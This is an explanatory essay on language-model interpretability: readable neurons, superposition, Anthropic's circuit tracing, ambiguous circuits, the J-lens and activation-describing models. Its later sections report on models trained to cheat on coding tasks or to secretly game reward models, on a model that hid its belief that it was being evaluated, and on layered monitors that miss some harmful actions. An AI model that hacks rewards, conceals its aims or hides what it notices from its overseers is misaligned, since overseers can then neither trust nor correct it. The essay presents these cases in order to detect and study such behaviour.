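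They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If the meaning changed from layer to layer, a person would need a new translation of w for every layer that uses it.

The figure of 1 per cent depends on the lens and on what counts as unrelated. A lens that translates vectors into words suits neurons that promote words, but it may miss the purpose of a neuron that tracks something else for later layers, such as the number of characters in the current line. The apostle and the password tool share only a name, so "John" is a word rather than a concept. Explaining this neuron in terms of names is accurate and predicts its effect on new prompts, but it doesn't show how the model distinguishes the two Johns.

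Shone and Dunlap argue that facts are spread across neurons but still readable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons seem to conflict with the evidence that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a way to reconcile them. She thinks that a well-trained model working near its full capacity compresses concepts in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She gives four reasons:

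- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost the model more than it gained.
- A Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into working parts, called VPD, found fewer active parts in the feed-forward networks than there are neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the need for compression. Its 32 layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has exactly one function.

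A neuron that represents a single concept can also filter out the interference this causes. With 100 concepts active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error in reading one of them was 0.16, compared with a true signal of 1. If a neuron stays inactive until its reading passes 0.5, an error will activate it only about once in 1,500 times. If the same neuron also represented an unrelated concept, its value alone wouldn't show which of the two was present. Later layers would have to compare it with other neurons, whose values are ambiguous too.

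A model can still store more facts than it has neurons, even if no neuron represents unrelated things. It could record each fact in a combination of general neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest. One hundred neurons have more than 75 million different combinations of five.

Linsefors's last reason doesn't settle the question. Some neurons would have to be shared if the parts outnumbered the neurons, but neurons can be shared even when they don't. For example, if "cat" is at (1, 1) and "car" is at (1, −1), there are two parts in two neurons, and both neurons are polysemantic. Her other reasons are about efficiency, and training doesn't always find the most efficient arrangement.

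Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the opposite view, describing each neuron's activation as contributing to several features, depending on the context. But the main difficulty they study would remain even if Linsefors were right. To check whether one neuron affects another, a person can take the dot product of the direction the first writes to and the direction the second reads from. Because the residual stream is crowded, many of these dot products are large by accident.

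In Llama 3.1 8B, there are 444,416 neurons in the layers after the first. If all the neurons' directions were random, a first-layer neuron would have a dot product larger than 0.0625 in absolute value, four times the typical size, with about 28 of them. These connections do no harm if the two neurons are never active together, but the weights alone don't show whether they are. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that are useless or harmful to the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. A person can therefore know what two neurons do and still misread the connection between them.

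### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

Several prominent researchers think Cammarata's findings change less than the public reaction suggested. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" was a fairer description in October than after Tigges and colleagues published their tests in November, but those tests don't show that the underlying problems have become easier. Yet Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called the field's pace of technical innovation incredible. Neel Nanda, who had also worked on the Othello experiments, finds the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

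Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function a person can name, but naming them doesn't meet Hilton's standard, which is to deduce what the network does from its weights. For example, someone could know that one neuron responds to Colorado and another promotes the word "Denver" without knowing whether the first ever activates the second, or what other conditions must hold when it does.

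Hilton also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, that his findings aren't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The 320 expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept in each layer for a single token form 51,040 pairs. If the effect of one neuron often depends on which others are active, labels for individual neurons will explain less than the interactions between them.

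## Whether readable parts add up to an explanation of an answer

To find out how a model's parts interact to produce a particular answer, researchers look for a circuit, the set of connected parts that carries out the computation. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the circuit behind a single answer. It explains some answers well but leaves out much of what the model does. Later work has raised the problem that several different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

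### Building a substitute for the model

Anthropic's researchers thought neurons were unsuitable for tracing directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's feed-forward networks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many units, called features, most of which are inactive at any one time, but it imitates the feed-forward calculation instead of reconstructing a hidden vector. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

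This substitute is only approximate, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They copy the attention weights from the original model and keep them fixed. At each layer and token, they also add back the difference between the real output and the transcoder's output as a constant, called an error term. The corrected substitute then reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt. A badly trained transcoder would also match exactly, with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

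With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a capital-city feature (activation 3, weight 0.4) and 0.3 from an error term. The total is 3.5, and the Texas feature supplies 57 per cent of it. The researchers draw every contribution as an arrow and call the result an attribution graph.

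Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. It scores each node (a feature, token or error term) by its influence on the answer along all paths. If Dallas supplies 80 per cent of the Texas feature's input, and Texas supplies 57 per cent of the Austin feature's input, Dallas's influence on Austin through Texas is 0.8 × 0.57, or 46 per cent. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. People can prune further, but the graph then explains less. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87 per cent of the input to its important nodes, and one with 27 nodes accounted for 58 per cent.

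A person then groups the features that play the same role on this prompt. For the acronym, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one group, because only the word's first letter, D, matters. Finally, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the arrows.

### From Dallas to Austin

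In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

The graph contained a two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not go through Texas. The researchers then intervened on the original model:

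| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, features that promote capitals hardly change, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress the features for "capital" | Features that promote capitals weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features that promote capitals | The model continues with something other than a capital |
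| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing. The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland, and there would be no reason for a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas to answer "Sacramento" when the researchers inserted them. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

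The suppression tests are less strict than they look. Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a bigger change than switching them off. They point out that the way the intervention works also guaranteed some effects on other features, so they regard changes in the model's answer as better evidence.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a version of the method for open models, also says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

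Without the corrections for each prompt, the substitute matches the original model much less closely. In an 18-layer test model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement is presumably higher on easier text. The transcoder's average error in reproducing the feed-forward outputs was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

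A substitute with the right outputs might still compute them differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but became less similar over further layers. The transcoder can also simplify too much. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read but hides features for Copenhagen and Denmark that appeared to strengthen each other.

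Attention is a larger gap, because the method copies the attention weights without explaining them. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention picked this word because it had followed "Aunt" before. When Haiku chose answer B to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

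A graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "unable to answer" features were inactive.

### The same circuit in neurons

Tracing the model's own neurons avoids the transcoder's error terms. Arora and colleagues, at the research group Transluce, first published such a method in November 2025. They began with verb agreement, for example whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They call a circuit faithful if the model keeps its preference when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average value, and complete if the preference disappears when the neurons inside the circuit are set to theirs. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures.

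These neurons explain why the model prefers "are" to "is", which is a narrower question than why it expects a verb at all. The neurons that make it expect a verb can stay at their average values without affecting the score. The circuit also had far more connections than neurons. When the researchers pruned connections instead of neurons, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep 80 per cent of the preference.

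They then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their program found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups that Anthropic had found. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

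This supports the two-step account, since it comes from a different model and different units. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram. The labels are also imprecise, as one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, carries further replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode.

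### Longer answers

An attribution graph explains one token, and an answer can contain hundreds. Each token depends on those already written, so explaining the last token may require explaining the ones before it.

The model sometimes plans a word long before writing it. Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied.

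Models that write out long chains of reasoning are harder to trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. This reduces the number of graphs but leaves the other tokens unexplained.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead work from outside the model, dividing the written reasoning into units and estimating how much each one affects the probability of what follows. The number of model runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of units. In tests with four reasoning models, their estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. The estimates can identify which sentences mattered to the answer, but not how the model used them.

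### More neurons per token in larger models

A study published on 28 November 2026 under the name inneratom-ai found that larger models needed more readable parts for each prediction, which suggests that tracing will not get easier as models grow. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers repeated Tigges and colleagues' test on each model, switching off its weakest activations until the loss had risen by the same 2.9 per cent.

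As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed rose in all four families of models without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
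| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The trend's direction looks solid because it is the same in every family and anyone can repeat the measurement on these models. Its size is less certain. The smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the largest OLMo model, so design matters as well as scale. The test also gets stricter as models improve. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the permitted rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.087 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. The researchers, who were posting on LessWrong for the first time, asked for criticism, particularly from Goodfire. They have yet to test Cammarata's claim that 90 per cent of neurons' poles have one main function.

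Even if that claim is true and every neuron has a perfect description, a person reading for 40 hours a week, at ten seconds per description, would need about 20 weeks to read the 286,000 descriptions for one token of the largest Gemma 3 model. As with the 20 readable features of an email, the person also wouldn't learn from the descriptions how the parts combine, and these neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

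However, a good explanation of one answer would probably need far fewer than 286,000 neurons. The study chose neurons by how active they were, although a very active neuron can have little effect on a particular answer. It also required the neurons it kept to preserve the model's predictions in general. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer to one question and found 257. They left out everything below a threshold to get such a small number, so the two explanations meet very different standards of completeness.

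### Two circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who find a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour may assume that they have found the model's method. A network with four neurons is enough to show why this can be wrong. Its task, called XOR, is to answer yes if exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1, and no if both are 0 or both are 1. Each neuron computes a simple sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

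- P = *a* + *b*
- Q = *a* + *b* − 1
- R = *a* − *b*
- S = *b* − *a*

The network answers yes if P − 2Q + R + S is greater than 0.5. Switching off one pair of neurons leaves the other to do the task alone:

| Inputs | P and Q only | R and S only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who found P and Q would say that the network checks whether the inputs add up to one, while someone who found R and S would say that it checks whether they differ. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour on all four normal inputs, and they disagree only when both inputs are ½. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help us choose between them.

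A single neuron can also have more than one reading. P is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If any value above 0 counts as "on", P computes "*a* or *b*". If only 2 counts, it computes "*a* and *b*". The way other neurons use P may rule out one of these readings.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched trained networks for cases where more than one explanation fits. For XOR, they used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each in which every neuron computes a logical function consistent with the neurons before it. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for places where interventions on the network matched them. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

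The ambiguity grew with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of combinations of circuit and reading rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the results don't predict how ambiguous a language model's circuits are.

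These counts exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. In the four-neuron network, six of the 16 possible sets of neurons do the task, but only two of those are pairs, and the other four add unneeded neurons to one of those pairs. P counts how many inputs are 1, so part of its ambiguity comes from insisting on a yes-or-no label. A description of all four neurons would remove the ambiguity, but researchers can't describe a large model that completely, so they look for small circuits.

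### When the mapping does the work

Interventions seem to offer a way to choose between explanations. To test whether a model uses the state to find the capital, researchers can run it on questions about Dallas and Oakland. They then copy the part of the hidden vector that holds the state from the Oakland run into the Dallas run and see if the answer becomes "Sacramento". To do this, they first need a mapping that separates the state from everything else in the vector. This mapping is usually linear, which assumes that the state occupies a set of directions.

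Without that restriction, the test can succeed on a model that doesn't represent states. If every prompt produces a different hidden vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved is almost always true of transformers, a mapping can recognise the prompt and look up the state in information stored in the mapping itself. After the swap, it can return whatever vector makes the model say "Sacramento". A probe that contains a chess engine has the same problem, but here the mapping also controls the output.

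Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some mapping between the two makes every such intervention succeed. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different vectors, that each layer has, for every possible output, a vector that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps.

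They also tested this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a neural network as the mapping, the researchers got perfect scores on test sentences even for Pythia models whose weights were still random. As in the dead-salmon experiments, the analysis found structure in untrained networks. Linear mappings distinguished trained from untrained models much better. In the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only after training.

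The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. It also does little to weaken the evidence from the Dallas experiment, because Anthropic trained its transcoder to imitate feed-forward outputs in general, not to make the swap between Texas and California succeed. The problem is worse for curved representations, because fitting a curve gives the researcher more freedom than fitting a line. A curve through a few averages is still good evidence if it also predicts the results of new interventions, unlike a large network trained to make the interventions succeed.

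### Explanations checked on familiar text

In the four-neuron network, the explanation "the inputs differ" works for every normal case but fails when both inputs are ½. An explanation of a language model can fail in the same way, and nobody can test it on every possible text.

The forum author testingthewaters considers this the main question about Goodfire's results on neurons. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour, which may appear only on unusual inputs. Testingthewaters proposes testing explanations on gibberish, attempts to trick the model, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, and documents that developers emphasise late in training, such as descriptions of the model's intended character. To test patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, testingthewaters suggests inventing a random system, listing some observations of it and asking the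 model for the next one.

Anthropic's method failed on one such input. The researchers asked Haiku for a program to search for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The error terms do show that the explanation is incomplete, whereas nothing in a neuron's label shows when the neuron is responding to something new.

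Testing an explanation on more ordinary text has limited value. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 random passages, its true error rate on similar text is very likely below 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 300,000 mistakes over a billion messages. The test puts no limit on the error rate for other kinds of text that users might send, such as disguised requests.

### Automation, summaries and narrower explanations

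Cammarata proposes that AI agents run the experiments, on a scale that people could not manage. Some of circuit tracing is already automated. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini group the features in each graph, which can take a researcher one or two hours. GPT-5 mini read descriptions of the features in Gemma 2 2B, sorted them into groups, and then merged or removed some groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

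The researchers tried it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in the graphs for 97 of them. Two of the other three graphs contained suitable features that the program had missed, and the third had none. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

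Another test compared the automatic groups with groups that people had made. A language model was given a description of a group and asked to pick the group's feature from ten. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time with automatic groups of similar size, 67 per cent with human ones and 22 per cent with random ones. This measures whether the groups are coherent, but not whether they explain the answer. The program doesn't look at the arrows between features.

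Automation can also help people decide where to look. Patel and colleagues had the program label graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and a second model selected ten for a person to read, two of which were interesting. In one, the model wrote "Fork" after a text about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

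*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Transluce system that groups neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which possible answers they promote. This can reveal more than the text just before an activation, because in all but the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding eight tokens were not enough to explain why neurons fired. The system also writes descriptions of the groups, which another model uses to predict the neurons' behaviour. On the capitals task, human and automatic descriptions worked about equally well for predicting what activates a group (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones were better for predicting its effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65). People still had to choose the number of groups.

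Grouping also reduces how much a person has to read. If a program sorted 286,000 neurons into groups of 100, and those groups into larger groups of 100, a person would start with 29 descriptions. If they opened one group at each level, they would read about 230 descriptions in total. This works only if the members of a group affect the answer in similar ways, so that a person can safely ignore the details of the groups they don't open.

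A summary of how a model does arithmetic can leave out too much. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features gives the last digit, 5, and another gives an estimate of around 92, which together produce 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Someone who knew only the label "addition" could not have predicted this. Patel and colleagues found that their program's labels were too coarse to capture this structure. The more detailed account also has limits, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the expected 92.

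The right level of detail depends on the question. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that promotes the word "during", but each one they found was active in only some of their 12 test prompts. They think researchers probably need features at several levels of generality, with broad ones for some questions and narrow ones for others.

Researchers can also limit an explanation to one behaviour. They then need to describe only the few hundred neurons that affect it, rather than the 286,000 that support the model's predictions in general. The explanation may not have to be unique either, since Méloux and colleagues suggest that predicting the behaviour or letting people control it may be enough for practical purposes. Anyone who gives the four-neuron network only zeros and ones can rely on either pair of neurons. But the explanation then has to include the limits of the behaviour. Arora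 and colleagues found their circuits for verb agreement using four sentence patterns, and a sentence with a different structure might depend on other neurons.

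## What a partial reading of a model is good for

An explanation that covers one behaviour can be enough for some purposes and useless for others. A smoke alarm helps a family that couldn't say how a fire would start, but an electrician can't use it to certify the wiring. People also want to read language models for different purposes, and this accounts for part of the disagreement about black boxes. Four purposes matter here, each of which requires more understanding than the one before:

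- describing what a model represents at some point in a text, such as an animal that the text only hints at
- detecting a kind of internal state that someone has already defined, such as recognition that a task is a test
- predicting what the model will do with new inputs
- ruling out a hidden behaviour, such as writing malicious code in rare circumstances

A description can be useful if it is right about a single text, but a detector has to be right about many and raise few false alarms. A prediction also depends on what the rest of the model does with the state. Ruling out a behaviour requires knowing about every state that could produce it, including states nobody has thought of.

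### From vectors to words

The logit lens reads a vector from the middle of a model as if no layers remained, whereas Anthropic's J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do. Suppose a middle layer of the toy model stores money in the first number and water in the second, the reverse of the last layer. The vector (0.5, 3) is mostly about water, but the logit lens gives "flooded" a score of 0.5 and "lent" a score of 3. If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, the J-lens swaps them too, giving "flooded" a score of 3 and "lent" a score of 0.5.

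*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) explains how to make this estimate for a real model. The researchers calculate how a small change in each number of a hidden vector affects each number of the final vectors, at the same position and at later ones. These derivatives form a matrix, called a Jacobian, which they average over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. To read a hidden vector, they multiply it by this matrix, apply the output step and sort the vocabulary by score.

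The averaging matters because a vector may promote a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. If a word remains after averaging, the vector tends to make the model produce it, immediately or later, in many contexts. The lens has one direction for each token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise.

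Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one experiment, they gave Sonnet the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens's lists in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in each hidden vector and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

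On 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the expected answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku and 70 per cent on Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers. The two should have taken effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction contained a little of the direction for "8" and the animal swap worked by inserting part of the new answer. The results therefore support the description "the model has worked out that the animal is a spider", though the swaps failed in nearly a third of trials even on Sonnet and Opus.

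### A small workspace

The model uses only a few of the lens's directions at once. In the middle layers, about 25 are typically active above chance, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that one can build from so few directions.

To test whether this small part has an outsized effect, the researchers found directions for unspoken concepts without using the lens, by averaging hidden vectors over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a J-space part, usually 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the J-space part was held at its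 original values. Most of the remainder's influence evidently passes through the small part that the lens can read.

The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the human brain that holds a little information at a time and makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts this information with the processing that controls posture and breathing. The comparison is about what the information does, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They revised their report partly in response to questions from two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, who discuss it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

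Tasks that bypass the J-space matter at least as much to anyone who wants to read a model. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's lists about equally often in both tasks, so a word in the list doesn't show that the model is using the concept for the current task.

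The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens's lists. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked Sonnet how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must track the length in both cases, probably using a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the lens shows the length only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

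Switching off the ten most active J-lens directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment judgements hardly changed. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

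### Descriptions in sentences

Someone reading a list of words has to guess how the words are related. If "shutdown" and "threat" both appear, the model may be treating a shutdown as a threat, or processing text about someone who does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to describe hidden vectors in sentences. A third model is trained to reconstruct each vector from its description alone. Both of these models start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning rewards them together for accurate reconstructions.

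An earlier approach appeared in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2025. It trains language models, called Activation Oracles, to answer questions about their own hidden vectors.

Sentences are easier to read than lists but harder to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description with a false detail can still score well. Suppose the subject of a text accounts for 90 per cent of a vector's variance and a suspicion of being tested for 1 per cent. A description that gets the subject right but invents the suspicion would lose very little of its score. This could easily happen, because the J-space has a large effect on answers but holds only a small share of the variance.

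Like any powerful decoder, the describing model might also recover the prompt from the vector and then write a plausible guess about what another model would think of it. If the prompt is a contrived story, "the model suspects a test" will sound right even if the vector contains no such suspicion. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this complaint and adds that nobody can trace which part of the vector led to which part of the description.

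Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by using other interpretability methods and varying the prompts. The model that reconstructs vectors also allows a more direct test. A researcher can delete one claim from a description, convert both versions back into vectors, and change the original model's hidden vector by the difference. If the original model's behaviour stays the same, the claim is probably false or irrelevant to what that model is doing.

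Imperfect descriptions can still be good leads. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped Anthropic find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In a test where AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than the alternatives, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. Investigators can check many descriptions and discard most of them, which protects them from errors that could mislead someone relying on a single description.

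### Detecting a known kind of state

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on a model that other researchers had taught to cheat. Those researchers first trained it on documents about cheating in programming tasks. It then learned to cheat on real tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary chats but not when it worked as a coding agent. Gurnee's team gave four versions of the model 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each response to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten words.

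The version without any of this training produced almost none of these words, while the other three produced many, even on a harmless request for a program that checks credit-card numbers. The signal appeared after the model had trained on the documents but before it had practised cheating. Safety training weakened the signal without removing it.

In a second model, trained to get high scores from flawed scoring systems and conceal this aim, the J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when the question was simple arithmetic. It never showed them in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word. The J-lens can therefore distinguish a model with a known fault from one without it. But the researchers knew what to look for, and an auditor who didn't might overlook these words in a list that also contained "AI", "chat" and "assistant".

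Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could detect harmful text with no extra training. They chose neurons by the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and the words that the J-lens associates with their output. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for detecting a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples.

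Detecting harm would be harder in a working system, where harmful actions are rare, even for a probe as accurate as Google DeepMind's detector of harmful requests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts probes in the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response.

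An example with invented numbers shows why a company would arrange its monitors this way. Suppose AI agents take a million actions in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A probe that catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If a slower reviewer then upholds 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which is few enough for people to investigate. About 14 harmful actions still get through. The calculation assumes that the probe and the reviewer err independently.

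### Predicting what a model will do

To make a prediction from a state, a person needs to know how the rest of the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about different facts related to the same word, such as France's capital, language and continent. If "France" in the J-space works like a variable in a program, replacing it with "China" should change each answer to the one for China. They tried 12 swaps on each of 16 kinds of question, about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. When they doubled the strength of the swap, this rose to 101, or 53 per cent.

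That is far better than chance, since the right word had to outrank every other word in the model's vocabulary. But it is too unreliable for anyone who needs to know what the model will do in a particular case. Swaps worked best for countries, which the lens had shown strongly before the intervention, and badly for numbers, which it had shown only weakly. So a person could tell to some extent which predictions to trust.

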